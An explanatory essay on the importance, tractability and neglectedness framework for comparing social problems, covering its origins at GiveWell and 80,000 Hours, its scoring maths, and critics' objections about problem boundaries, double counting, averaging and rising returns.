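# Objections to the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework

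## How the framework scores a problem

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is a method for comparing social problems by how much good an extra dollar, or an extra person's work, would do on each. Its users ask how much good solving a problem would do (importance), how easily effort makes progress on it (tractability) and how little effort it already gets (neglectedness). Foundations use the answers to choose what to fund, and career advisers use them to suggest what to work on. The framework is most common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. They often want to compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war, for which no shared statistics exist.

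Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, first developed the framework around 2013, according to *ITN framework* (2022), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. He was then working on GiveWell Labs, a project to find promising causes for large donors, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) planned to ask of each cause what the problem was, which interventions were possible and who else was working on it. It would favour causes with unusually little philanthropic funding for their importance and tractability. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Karnofsky named the criteria importance, tractability and crowdedness. He thought his team could tell enormously important policy areas from reasonably important ones, and reasonably important ones from relatively unimportant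 ones, but could say little more with confidence.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute developed the mathematics in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), which modelled the value of putting one more dollar into such research. His expression had three terms that matched Karnofsky's three criteria. He had not set out to reproduce them, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust. The version people now quote most is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The career-advice nonprofit rewrote its scoring system in 2017 with help from the institute's staff, and it calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness.

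### The value of the next dollar

A donor wants to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar will do. The average good done by earlier dollars can be a poor guide to this. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of 80,000 Hours' career guide, gives the example of childhood vaccination. In the 2000s, a donor who paid to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa could expect to save a life for about $300 at 2025 prices. The cheapest ways to save a life now cost about $3,000. Gavi, the international vaccine funder, and similar organisations have funded most of the cheap opportunities, so an individual donor can infer little from vaccination's excellent record about what a new donation would achieve.

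Economists call this pattern diminishing returns: people take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, applies this to a grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed roughly 7,420 in that age group across the high-income countries. A year of preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. The first dollars should therefore go to malaria. As the programme grows, the cheapest opportunities run out, until a further dollar saves no more lives there than it would in cancer treatment. From then on both deserve money, though Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that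 point. Any ranking of problems therefore holds only at a given level of spending.

### Three ratios and one slope

To estimate marginal cost-effectiveness, 80,000 Hours breaks it into three ratios. Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes them out in roughly this form:

- Scale: how much good each percentage point of progress on the problem does
- Solvability: how many percentage points of progress come from raising the problem's resources by 1%
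- Neglectedness: by what percentage one more worker or dollar raises those resources

When the three ratios are multiplied together, the middle terms cancel. Progress on the problem is the bottom of the first ratio and the top of the second, and the percentage rise in resources is the bottom of the second and the top of the third. This leaves the good that each extra worker or dollar does, the quantity the donor wanted. The multiplication itself is always valid, so a bad answer means that someone put in a bad number or changed the meaning of a term partway through. Critics dispute how people apply the definitions.

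The same thing in calculus makes the role of neglectedness clearer. Let I be the good that would come from solving the whole problem, R the resources it gets now, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. If every percentage point of the problem is worth the same, the value of the next dollar is the slope of I × p(R):

marginal value = I × p′(R) = I × (R p′(R)) × (1/R)

The second step only multiplies and divides by R. The term R p′(R) is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. The term 1/R is neglectedness, the proportional increase in resources from one more dollar. For a problem that gets $100 million a year, that increase is one part in a hundred million.

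This identity holds whether or not returns diminish. But 1/R is informative by itself only if tractability stays roughly steady as R grows. Tractability stays exactly steady when returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources achieves the same amount. In that case p(R) = a + k ln R for constants a and k, so the slope p′(R) is k/R, tractability R p′(R) is k, and the marginal value is I × k/R. If two problems then match in scale and tractability, and one gets $1 billion a year while the other gets $10 billion, the next dollar does ten times as much good on the first.

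(A full doubling solves k × ln 2 of the problem, or about 0.69k. Scoring solvability by a doubling, as 80,000 Hours does, therefore understates the very next dollar by about 30%, which is trivial beside the other errors in these estimates.)

Cotton-Barratt made the theoretical case for logarithmic returns in a separate essay. The argument applies to a field with many distinct problems whose difficulty ranges over several powers of ten, with about the same number of problems at each level and no link between difficulty and benefit. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, clearing each level takes ten times the resources of the level below and yields roughly the same benefit. Total benefit therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent.

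Returns stay roughly logarithmic even if researchers choose problems badly. In one simulated field of 100 problems, all worked on in parallel, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4. Strictly logarithmic returns would have halved it. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields in which a single discovery matters far more than the rest.

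In practice, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that the organization modelled GiveWell's returns as diminishing more slowly. Under that model, a tenfold increase in money reduces the value of the next dollar to about 42% of what it was, compared with 10% under logarithmic returns. For some problems, returns may not diminish at all.

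### Turning ratios into points

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, because the quantities differ enormously between problems. By its figures, for example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so users add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios.

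The main columns of its scoring tables are related as follows. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health.

| Score | Scale: QALYs saved each year if solved | Scale: or this reduction in extinction risk | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1 billion | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
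| 10 | 10 million | 0.01% | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

A problem that does well on more than one measure of scale gets the highest of its scores. 80,000 Hours used its own judgement to decide how the measures compare, and treats a 1% reduction in extinction risk as equal to a billion QALYs a year. It calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to a person's values, and admits it does not fully explain its reasoning.

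Suppose that curing a hypothetical disease would save 100 million QALYs a year. It scores 12 points for scale, the same as curing cancer. Governments and charities spend $100 million a year on it, so it scores 6 points for neglectedness. Experts think that doubling this spending would solve 1% of the problem, which adds 4 points for tractability and brings the total to 22.

Undoing the logarithms converts the score of 22 back into QALYs. Doubling spending on the disease from $100 million to $200 million a year would save 1% of 100 million QALYs, or one million, at $100 per QALY. The neglectedness table equates $100 million with 1,000 full-time staff, so each of 1,000 new workers would save 1,000 QALYs a year. This matches 80,000 Hours' own conversion, in which a total of 20 means 100 QALYs a year per extra person and 24 means 10,000. If the disease already received $1 billion a year and everything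 else were the same, it would score 20, and each new worker would save a tenth as many QALYs.

The 1% in this example is an expected value, so a guaranteed 1% reduction and a 1-in-100 chance of a complete cure would get the same score.

### How far tractability can vary

Solvability is usually the hardest of the three inputs to score, because it requires a forecast of what doubling next year's budget would achieve. By contrast, there are records of spending and, for many diseases, of the burden of illness. Where progress depends on new techniques, solvability scores are mostly judgement calls.

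A rule of thumb among the framework's users is that most problems people seriously consider lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. The argument assumes logarithmic returns and a typical problem on which one doubling of resources gives a 10% chance of success. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few problems that easy remain unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would gain only 1% per doubling, so ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, would bring the chance of success to just 10%, which is very pessimistic for a problem people know to be soluble. Most problems should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling.

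The top of that range is secure, since nobody can solve more than all of a problem. The bottom rests on intuition about what a thousandfold increase in effort could do, though Cotton-Barratt's model gives it some independent support. In that model, tractability is p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is the work done so far and p is the probability of a solution by the time total work reaches y. If p is one half, tractability is about 0.11 when y is a hundred times z, and about 0.036 when y is a million times z. Misjudging the work needed by a factor of 10,000 therefore changes tractability by only a factor of three.

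The rule has exceptions, however. A perpetual motion machine has almost no chance of success at any budget, so p is very small. Sending people to other stars may be possible one day, but no amount of work close to today's level would do it, so the model does not apply. The rule also fails where nobody has a plan for solving the problem, or where returns are far from logarithmic. It covers problems that might be soluble and might turn out to be easy, and someone has to establish that a problem is of this kind before using the rule. When the rule does apply, scale and neglectedness decide most of the ranking, because their tables span factors of a hundred million and a million respectively.

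### The checklist and the formula

Many people use the framework without multiplying its factors. Karnofsky looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the others compared with similar standouts. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) still describes the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness that should be weighed together. Its main example is lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but received only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before the organisation launched a dedicated fund in 2024. The evidence of tractability was a case from Bangladesh, not an estimate of what share of the world's lead problem would be solved by doubling resources. The authorities there acted on lead in turmeric, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

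Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. Weighting the factors differently is sensible in a checklist but would be odd in the formula, except to correct for noisy estimates, since a tenfold change in any factor changes the product tenfold.

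Many objections apply to only one of the two versions, the informal checklist or the formula. With the checklist, a user may count crowdedness twice, marking a problem down for neglectedness and again for tractability because each additional dollar achieves so little. The formula avoids this by defining tractability as what doubling the budget would achieve, whatever its current size. But the formula needs three numbers, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. 80,000 Hours considers the checklist good enough for many situations.

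80,000 Hours has "a reasonable level of confidence" that one problem is more effective to work on than another if it scores at least 4 points higher. It considers a gap of 3 points or fewer more like a close call. This is a very wide margin of error, since 3 points is a factor of about thirty. If the hundredfold rule holds, the margin is so wide that tractability alone could only just separate two problems with any confidence. 80,000 Hours is also reluctant to give top marks for neglectedness. Unless it has searched thoroughly, it assumes that a problem already receives at least $1 million a year, because even obscure problems tend to attract somebody.

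The framework's scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours does not believe this. A very high score may be the result of a mistake. The future is also so hard to predict that work on a seemingly unimportant problem may turn out to be unexpectedly useful, which limits how much more effective work on any other problem can be. These are both good reasons to shrink the gap, but neither provides a rule for how much to shrink it. If two problems differ by 8 points, the scores show which one ranks higher, but people have to decide by other means how much more effective it is to work on.

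## Setting the problem's boundary and keeping the factors apart

Before scoring a problem, an evaluator has to decide what it includes. "Global health" could mean HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in the poorest countries, or every disease in middle-income countries as well. The formula works with either boundary, provided all three factors use the same one.

### Narrow and broad problems

80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health. Likewise, improving health in Kenya looks better than improving it in Costa Rica. These results are correct, but they mislead people who compare a narrow problem in one field with a broad problem in another. A motivated person can also raise or lower a problem's rating by redefining it.

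Critics illustrate this with an extreme case, a cause that consists of helping one poor person. Suppose that a dollar does the same good for anyone in poverty, and that poverty as a whole rates badly because it already gets a lot of money. A donor picks out one person who receives no aid and declares that helping this person is a separate cause. Because nobody spends anything on it, its scale divided by its resources is infinite, even though a dollar does no more good there than elsewhere in poverty relief.

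Ranking problems by scale and neglectedness alone can mislead, because the result depends on how broadly each problem is defined. Including tractability corrects the error wherever spending is above zero. Suppose a million people each need $1,000 to escape poverty, and donors have provided half of the $1 billion total. Doubling that $500 million would help the remaining 500,000 people, at $1,000 each. Now treat one person who has received $1 as a separate problem. Doubling that dollar solves 0.1% of the problem, which is also $1,000 per person. But the ratio of scale to resources, measured as people in need per dollar already spent, is 0.002 for poverty as a whole and 1 for the single person. Ranking by that ratio puts the single person 500 times ahead.

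Defenders of the ratio call the one-person cause an edge case and reply that economists still find price elasticities useful even though they break down at zero. This analogy deals with the infinity but not with the factor of 500, which appeared after somebody had already spent a dollar. A donor can still learn something by comparing malaria with diabetes by size and spending, and that comparison is safer because both are whole diseases of similar breadth.

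*Against neglectedness* (2017), an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, also raises the problem of zero against the full formula. If a problem gets no resources, any contribution is an infinite percentage increase, so solvability is zero or undefined, as if a problem that nobody had worked on could not be solved. The first dollar can still have an ordinary value. Only the percentage calculation fails, and a user can avoid it by estimating the share of the problem solved per dollar. A user can also assume that every problem already gets $1 million, as 80,000 Hours usually does, as long as they then score solvability as the effect of another $1 million.

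The right boundary can also depend on what the money buys. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, spent its early years testing and popularising unconditional cash transfers. If the method succeeded, it could help the one to two billion people with extremely low incomes, so their number was a sensible measure of scale. Many people in international development now know the case for cash transfers, and a further donation mostly funds more transfers. The better measure is now how poor the recipients are, and a donor who kept using the old one would overestimate the value of a donation.

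### The cause-stuffing pump

A broad boundary can also inflate a problem's score. This trick, known as the cause-stuffing pump, exploits the rule of thumb that tractability varies by at most a hundredfold.

An evaluator might start with a plan to vaccinate 100 people, then expand the problem to include 100,000 unvaccinated people in an active war zone, who are extremely hard to reach. Scale rises about 1,000-fold. Neglectedness barely changes, because almost nobody was spending money on the new group. The evaluator cuts tractability by a factor of 100, the most the rule allows, because the larger problem is harder. The problem now looks ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people.

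Measuring tractability would remove the gain. If doubling the budget would vaccinate 50 people, tractability is 50% with the old boundary and about 0.05% with the new one. This 1,000-fold fall cancels the rise in scale. The rule of thumb gave the wrong answer because nobody had checked that it applied to the enlarged problem.

The same thing can happen by accident when a problem has a grand but vague goal. An evaluator might take "preparing for an intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, to include the ideal use of all resources beyond Earth. This adds enormous scale, but there may be no plan for influencing how those resources are used. A narrower version of the mistake is to score an approach as if it could solve the whole problem. Vaccines cannot prevent every illness, however much is spent on them. If an approach could solve at most 5% of a problem, the evaluator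 should multiply scale by 0.05 before applying any rule of thumb about tractability.

A broad boundary is justified when some work helps with many sub-problems at once, because an evaluator who looked at each sub-problem separately would miss that work. Otherwise the broad problem is a collection of separate problems, and the usual returns curve assumes that each new dollar goes to the best remaining one. If donors spread money across them at random, progress will be slower than the curve implies. An evaluator who expects donors to put all their money into one part should score that part alone.

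A simple check is to redraw the boundary and score the problem again, assuming the next dollar still funds the same work. The total should stay the same, and if it changes, at least one factor is wrong.

### Which resources to count

An evaluator can also use a wider boundary for scale than for spending. Take "improving institutional decision-making", a cause discussed in effective altruism. An evaluator might measure its scale by how much the world would gain if important institutions made better decisions, but count spending only on people who describe their work by that name. Auditors, civil-service trainers and many others also improve those decisions. If the named field gets $10 million a year and the rest of this work gets $10 billion, leaving out the rest understates spending about a thousandfold and raises the neglectedness score from 2 to 8.

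For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together. The evaluator can count all the relevant spending, limit the problem's scale to what the named field could achieve, or give tractability a much lower score. Any one of these corrections is enough, and applying two would penalise the problem twice.

Even 80,000 Hours makes a mistake when scoring neglectedness. It tells users to take the lower score when money and staff give different ones. But it gives its example, a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time workers, a score of 4, although $10 billion scores 2 in its own table.

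#### Direct and indirect effort

When it scores neglectedness, 80,000 Hours usually leaves out indirect effort, meaning helpful work by people with other aims. For example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole is far larger, and 80,000 Hours thinks it probably accounts for most of the progress. It says leaving this work out does no harm because the solvability score makes up for it. Doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem if indirect effort produces most of the progress.

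The algebra supports this reply. Let D be direct spending and E indirect spending, suppose that a dollar of each is equally useful, and let returns be logarithmic in their sum. Then:

marginal value = I × kD/(D + E) × 1/D = I × k/(D + E)

Leaving out E makes neglectedness, 1/D, too high, and solvability falls by exactly enough to correct it.

The correction can be very large. Suppose direct spending is $10 million and indirect spending is $990 million, on a problem where doubling all the spending would solve 10%. Doubling only the direct part raises the total by 1% and solves about 0.14% of the problem. Someone who counts only direct spending but leaves solvability at 10% will overstate the value of the next dollar about seventyfold. Even someone who lowers solvability to 1%, the bottom of the usual hundredfold range, will overstate it about sevenfold. 80,000 Hours' reply therefore holds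 only for users who estimate the effect of more direct work on this particular problem instead of using a default solvability score.

Some indirect work is also less useful than direct work. 80,000 Hours suggests that users could weight each kind of spending by how well it targets the problem, provided they use the same weighted total for both neglectedness and solvability.

#### Past, future and opposing effort

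This year's budget can be a poor measure of how much easy work remains. A field may receive little money now because earlier researchers tried its best ideas and gave up, or its funding may be about to grow. If a problem gets $10 million this year and will get $2 billion over the next twenty years, someone who assumes a constant budget will expect a total of only $200 million. If returns are logarithmic in the twenty-year total, and work is equally useful whenever people do it, this mistake makes today's dollar look ten times as valuable as it is.

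80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* assesses neglectedness by how much effort others *will* invest. That is the better question, but answering it requires a forecast instead of a spending record. 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today, but it has no general way to account for future effort.

Some efforts also work against each other. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate campaigners who promote nuclear power and others who oppose it. Suppose the two sides together spend $400 million and cancel each other out, while another $100 million does useful work. Counting all $500 million makes the problem look five times less neglected. In the formula, solvability rises to compensate, because a 1% increase in spending now means $5 million of extra useful work instead of $1 million, but only if the whole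 increase goes to useful work. If the evaluator imagines every existing activity growing by 1%, most of the new money cancels out too. The evaluator should therefore assume that the increase goes to the work the donor would fund.

Nobody can count all the spending on a problem, so people often compare only part of it, such as American spending in 2023 on farmed animals and on wildlife conservation. This is reasonable if each part is about the same fraction of its total. It can mislead if Americans care unusually strongly about one of the problems, if volunteers do much of the work on one of them, or if one budget is changing quickly. Malaria and diabetes are safer to compare this way than two problems with little in common.

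Evaluators can also underestimate neglectedness. Nuclear risk as a whole may get a reasonable amount of money while preparing for a nuclear winter gets very little. Evaluators should therefore score nuclear winter as a separate problem, with its own scale. They need to take similar care with new methods. Fracking gave drillers access to new deposits of oil and gas, so a century of conventional drilling was a poor guide to what the next well would yield. But someone assessing fracking should count only the newly accessible deposits, because earlier drillers had already taken much of the rest.

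#### Neglected compared with what?

Almost any cause is neglected by some standard. Campaigners can compare climate spending with the trillions that stopping climate change might cost, or with the budget of a richer field. Clean energy looks underfunded next to university education and very well funded next to farmed animal welfare. A donor choosing between clean energy and low-carbon food needs to compare those two, and none of these other comparisons helps with that.

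The same complaint applies to large numbers. *Against neglectedness* objected that 80,000 Hours had listed $8 billion a year of direct US government spending on climate change as an argument against working on it. An entrepreneur would not usually avoid an industry just because it had received a lot of money. The formula needs a figure for current resources, not a judgment that a problem is neglected or crowded. Whether $8 billion is a lot or a little depends on the problem's scale and solvability.

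### Counting the same fact three times

If people use the everyday meanings of importance, tractability and neglectedness, the fact that few people work on a problem can raise all three scores and so make up most of the case for it. It raises the neglectedness score directly. It also raises the importance score, because the problem remains serious when so few people work on it, and the tractability score, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches.

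On 80,000 Hours' scale, a tenfold advantage in neglectedness is worth 2 points. If the evaluator enters it under all three factors, it counts for 6 points, a thousandfold advantage. By 80,000 Hours' margin of error, this triple counting turns a close call into a fairly confident ranking.

The formula's definition of tractability removes one of these errors, but evaluators should also measure scale and tractability against the same problem, either the original one or what remains of it. 80,000 Hours defines solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the resources would solve. Suppose a disease used to kill a million people a year, and vaccination has reduced this to 100,000. If doubling the budget would prevent half of the remaining deaths, it would save 50,000 lives a year. An evaluator who applies that 50% to the original million would wrongly get 500,000.

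For informal scoring, the usual remedy is to judge each factor while holding the others fixed. The evaluator asks how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, rather than how important it is now, or compares its importance with that of equally neglected problems. The evaluator judges tractability the same way and must make these adjustments for every problem in the comparison.

One objection to scoring the three factors separately is that it loses information. The evaluator splits an overall judgement of a cause's effectiveness into three parts and multiplies them back together, with a chance of error at each step. Scoring tractability this way also means ignoring how much work people are already doing. This is a good reason not to split an existing overall estimate. The objection is weaker where the evidence arrives in separate pieces, such as a count of deaths and a record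 of spending, because there is no overall estimate to split. Comparing equally neglected problems is also often easier than imagining that nobody had ever worked on malaria.

### Multiplying averages

*Against neglectedness* says that the middle terms of the formula are no more relevant than multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros (from *Game of Thrones*), since they cancel. This is true algebraically, but the terms can still help with the estimate, because people can find records of spending on malaria and form a view about what doubling it would do. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld 2017) makes a more practical complaint. The product equals expected value under suitably idealised definitions, but the factors are then no longer heuristics, and people probably do not apply them that way.

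The identity holds for any definite values of scale, solvability and neglectedness, even if the factors are closely related. Independence matters when the evaluator is uncertain about the factors and multiplies their averages.

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be large and difficult or small and easy. In the first case, its scale is 100 and doubling resources would solve 1% of it. In the second, its scale is 1 and doubling resources would solve all of it. The doubling does 1 unit of good in either case, so its expected value is 1. But multiplying the average scale (50.5) by the average solvability (50.5%) gives about 25.5.

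The missing term is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

E[S × T] = E[S] × E[T] + Cov(S, T)

Here S is scale and T is tractability. Their covariance is about −24.5, which brings 25.5 down to 1. If the large problem were the easy one, the true answer would be about 50, and multiplying the averages would give only half of that. If neglectedness is also uncertain, the correction needs a covariance for each pair of factors and a term for how all three vary together.

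Scale, solvability and neglectedness are plausibly related in real problems. Nobody knows exactly which wild animals can suffer. If far more species can than people expect, the problem is larger, and a given programme may solve a smaller share of it. But if insects turn out to be cheaper to help than mammals, the larger problem could be more solvable. Large, solvable problems may also attract more money in future, which would make them less neglected.

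Some defenders of the formula accept that the factors depend on each other but think critics exaggerate the effect. They also concede that a full correction would be too unwieldy for most users. How much the effect can matter depends on how uncertain the factors are. For two positive factors, dividing each one's standard deviation by its mean and multiplying the two ratios gives an upper limit on how far the true expected value can be from the product of the averages, as a fraction of that product. If both ratios are 0.2, the error is at most 4%. In the example above, both are about 0.98, so the limit is 96%, and the true value is 96% below the product. The defenders are right about well-measured problems, but not about problems whose scale and solvability could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

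Averaging the points instead of the underlying quantities causes a separate error. Suppose solving a problem has a 10% chance of saving a billion QALYs a year, which scores 14 for scale, and a 90% chance of saving a million, which scores 8. The average score is 8.6. But the average number of QALYs is about 101 million, which scores 12, so averaging the points understates scale about fiftyfold. Evaluators who do this will be biased against problems with a small chance of a very large benefit.

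The points also can't represent harm, because a negative number has no logarithm. An evaluator who thinks work on a problem might backfire has to include that possibility before converting anything into points. The safest method is to write down a few scenarios, multiply the factors within each, average the results weighted by probability, and then take the logarithm.

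## Judging what the next dollar or person achieves

A dollar would not necessarily do more good on a problem with less funding than malaria, even if each further dollar spent on malaria does less good than the one before. The comparison depends on how much good the early dollars do on each problem and how quickly returns fall, and total spending is a poor guide to either.

### Two problems with different curves

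Suppose that solving either of two problems would do 100 units of good, and that spending r solves this share of a problem:

p(r) = 1 − exp(−r/K)

Here r is current annual spending on the problem, in millions of dollars, and K is the annual spending that would solve about 63% of it, so K is larger for problems that take more work. Returns diminish from the first dollar, and the next $1 million does about (100/K) × exp(−r/K) units of good.

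| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Current spending, r | 100 | 10 |
| Neglectedness, 1/r | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tractability, r p′(r) | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Good done by the next $1 million | 0.09 | 0.01 |

B is ten times more neglected than A, but the next dollar does nine times as much good on A. An extra dollar does more good on A until A receives about $2.3 billion a year, which is 230 times B's budget.

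The full formula gives the right answer, because A is about ninety times more tractable. On 80,000 Hours' scale, A scores 6 for neglectedness and about 6 for solvability, while B scores 8 and 2, so A wins by 2 points. Someone who looks only for big, neglected problems, or who scores all three factors but gives both problems the same default solvability, will put B 2 points ahead. Even someone who lowers B's solvability to 1% per doubling, the bottom of the usual hundredfold range, will get a tie.

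B has received less money than A, but it also needs far more. *Against neglectedness* suggests that returns fall more slowly on problems that take more work, because there are more easy tasks to do. By that reasoning, a given sum should exhaust the easy work on schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, long before it would in global governance. Oesterheld also thinks it is difficult to infer the value of adding resources from the amount a problem has already received. If returns were logarithmic and both problems were equally tractable, an extra dollar would achieve ten times as much on B as on A. A donor who relies on neglectedness is therefore assuming that returns diminish in similar ways on both problems.

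### Returns that rise

On some problems, early dollars achieve less than later ones. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) discusses baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, animal-welfare problems that seemingly nobody was working on. Saulius had counted this neglect as an advantage. But the first people to work on such a problem have no earlier research to build on, and they have to staff a new organisation with beginners and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Someone who wants to expand suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund an existing one or hire people who have run one before.

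Some expertise carries over. Animal advocates already know how to lobby legislators, and they have an audience that cares about animals. Their campaigns against companies would be harder to reuse, because saulius does not think the baitfish business has the public-facing companies that such campaigns need. He considers set-up costs a minor argument against new causes, since what people learn from trying one may outweigh them.

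Set-up costs make the size of a donor's budget important. Suppose a new field needs $400,000 before it helps anyone, after which each dollar does one unit of good, while an established charity does half a unit per dollar. A donor with $500,000 would average only 0.2 units per dollar in the new field and should choose the charity. A donor with $1 million would average 0.6 and should choose the new field, but splitting the million between two such fields would lower the average to 0.2. The first dollar given to a new field achieves nothing by itself, so donors need to consider what their whole budget would do. Small donors can still take part if they coordinate, for instance through a fundraising platform that returns everyone's money unless pledges reach a target.

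*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* replies that the formula can include set-up costs, since it is just the chain rule from calculus. Saulius accepts this but finds the formula confusing for new causes, and thinks it is easier to ask directly what he could do and what that might achieve. He is right about fields that have no existing budget to double.

#### How common are rising returns?

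80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. A charity's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth, because staff can specialise and costs such as legal registration stay about the same. Across a whole problem, 80,000 Hours expects returns to rise only when the field is tiny, which its career guide puts at fewer than 100 people. It is unsure even about that, because early work on a new problem has the added value of showing whether more work would be worthwhile.

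In 80,000 Hours' table, a problem with 100 full-time staff gets a neglectedness score of 8. Any problem that scores higher for staff has fewer people than that, so its returns may still be rising, which makes the scores least reliable for the problems that look most neglected.

Returns must fall eventually. If a programme could save lives for $100 each without limit, $1 trillion would save ten billion people, more than are alive. But this does not show that returns are already falling at today's budgets. Competition gives some reason to expect that they are for businesses, because a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and keep expanding until those costs stop falling. A charity whose unit costs would fall with growth would have to convince donors of this, and many donors never check whether such claims are true.

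80,000 Hours cites as evidence research on crop yields, medicine and semiconductors, where further progress takes more and more work. Whether returns have fallen in semiconductors depends on how one measures progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors. Returns per researcher have therefore fallen in percentage terms but risen more than 50,000-fold in absolute terms. The absolute number of lives saved matters for a malaria programme, so evidence about percentage returns is of little use in judging it.

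Feng argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, with each extra contribution achieving more than the last at first and less later. He accepts that returns diminish from the start where each piece of work stands alone, as with handing out bed nets. But solar panels become more useful as others build storage and grid connections. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, mostly into solar. Solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and Feng thinks it is just entering its phase of rapid growth. He thinks a donor guided by neglectedness would wrongly prefer geothermal power. He makes a similar case for alternative proteins such as cultivated meat, which have received over $2 billion in public funding but have yet to reach large-scale production.

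The solar example is weak as advice to a donor. Costs can keep falling as an industry grows, but an extra $1 million on top of hundreds of billions hardly changes how fast they fall. Geothermal power may have an S-shaped curve of its own, and a donor who brought its growth phase forward by a year could do more good than one who paid for more solar panels. Alternative proteins are a better example, because a donor could fund shared research or a pilot plant that the field still lacks.

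#### Problems that pay off only when finished

A half-developed vaccine protects nobody. *Against neglectedness* calls cases like this "clustered value problems" and counts cold fusion and the elimination of an infectious disease among them. Nearly all the value comes with the last percentage point of progress, so it makes little sense to ask what the next one is worth. The essay proposes averaging the value over the whole job instead. It concludes that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems, since all the work has to be done and every hour of it counts equally.

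80,000 Hours responds by counting a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as 10% of the problem solved. This works well when nobody knows how much work the problem needs. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* models that uncertainty with a log-uniform distribution, in which the solution is equally likely to lie within any doubling of effort. Suppose a solution could cost anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion, and other people will spend $1 billion, which gives them a 50% chance of success. Another $1 billion would raise that chance by about 7.5 percentage points, and so would each doubling after that until the total nears $100 billion. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the benefits would all come at once.

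The averaging fails when people know the cost. If a solution needs $5 billion and donors will never give more than $1 billion, another $1 million achieves nothing. An evaluator who scored the problem as one-fifth solved would recommend wasting the money. Political campaigns can have the same structure. If a bill is ten votes short, winning nine more does not pass it, and an eleventh adds nothing. But campaigners rarely know the count in advance, so an extra supporter usually adds some chance of success.

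### Why nobody is working on it

People may have ignored a problem because they looked into it and judged it hopeless. If all other donors were well informed, shared a given donor's values and put each dollar where it would do the most good, they would move money until the next dollar did equal good on every problem they funded. The unfunded problems would be those on which even the first dollar did less good. Neglectedness would then be useless for comparing funded problems, and a complete lack of funding would be a bad sign.

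Real donors are much less careful than this, but many have some relevant knowledge. Even when two problems seem equally large and solvable, one may be more neglected because other funders have seen a flaw that the evaluator missed. If this happens often, neglected problems will tend to be less solvable than they look. Yet critics have pointed out that 80,000 Hours gave almost the same solvability score to every problem on its list, so much of the ranking depends on neglectedness.

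Neglect is a stronger warning when more people have investigated the problem. Suppose half of all candidate problems are hopeless, and a funder who investigates turns down 90% of the hopeless ones and 30% of the promising ones. After one rejection, the chance that a problem is promising falls from 50% to 25%, but a tenfold advantage in neglectedness easily outweighs that drop. After three independent rejections, the chance falls to under 4%, which more than cancels the advantage. If nobody has investigated, the lack of funding is no warning. Funders therefore help others interpret neglect when they publish the options they rejected, as GiveWell does.

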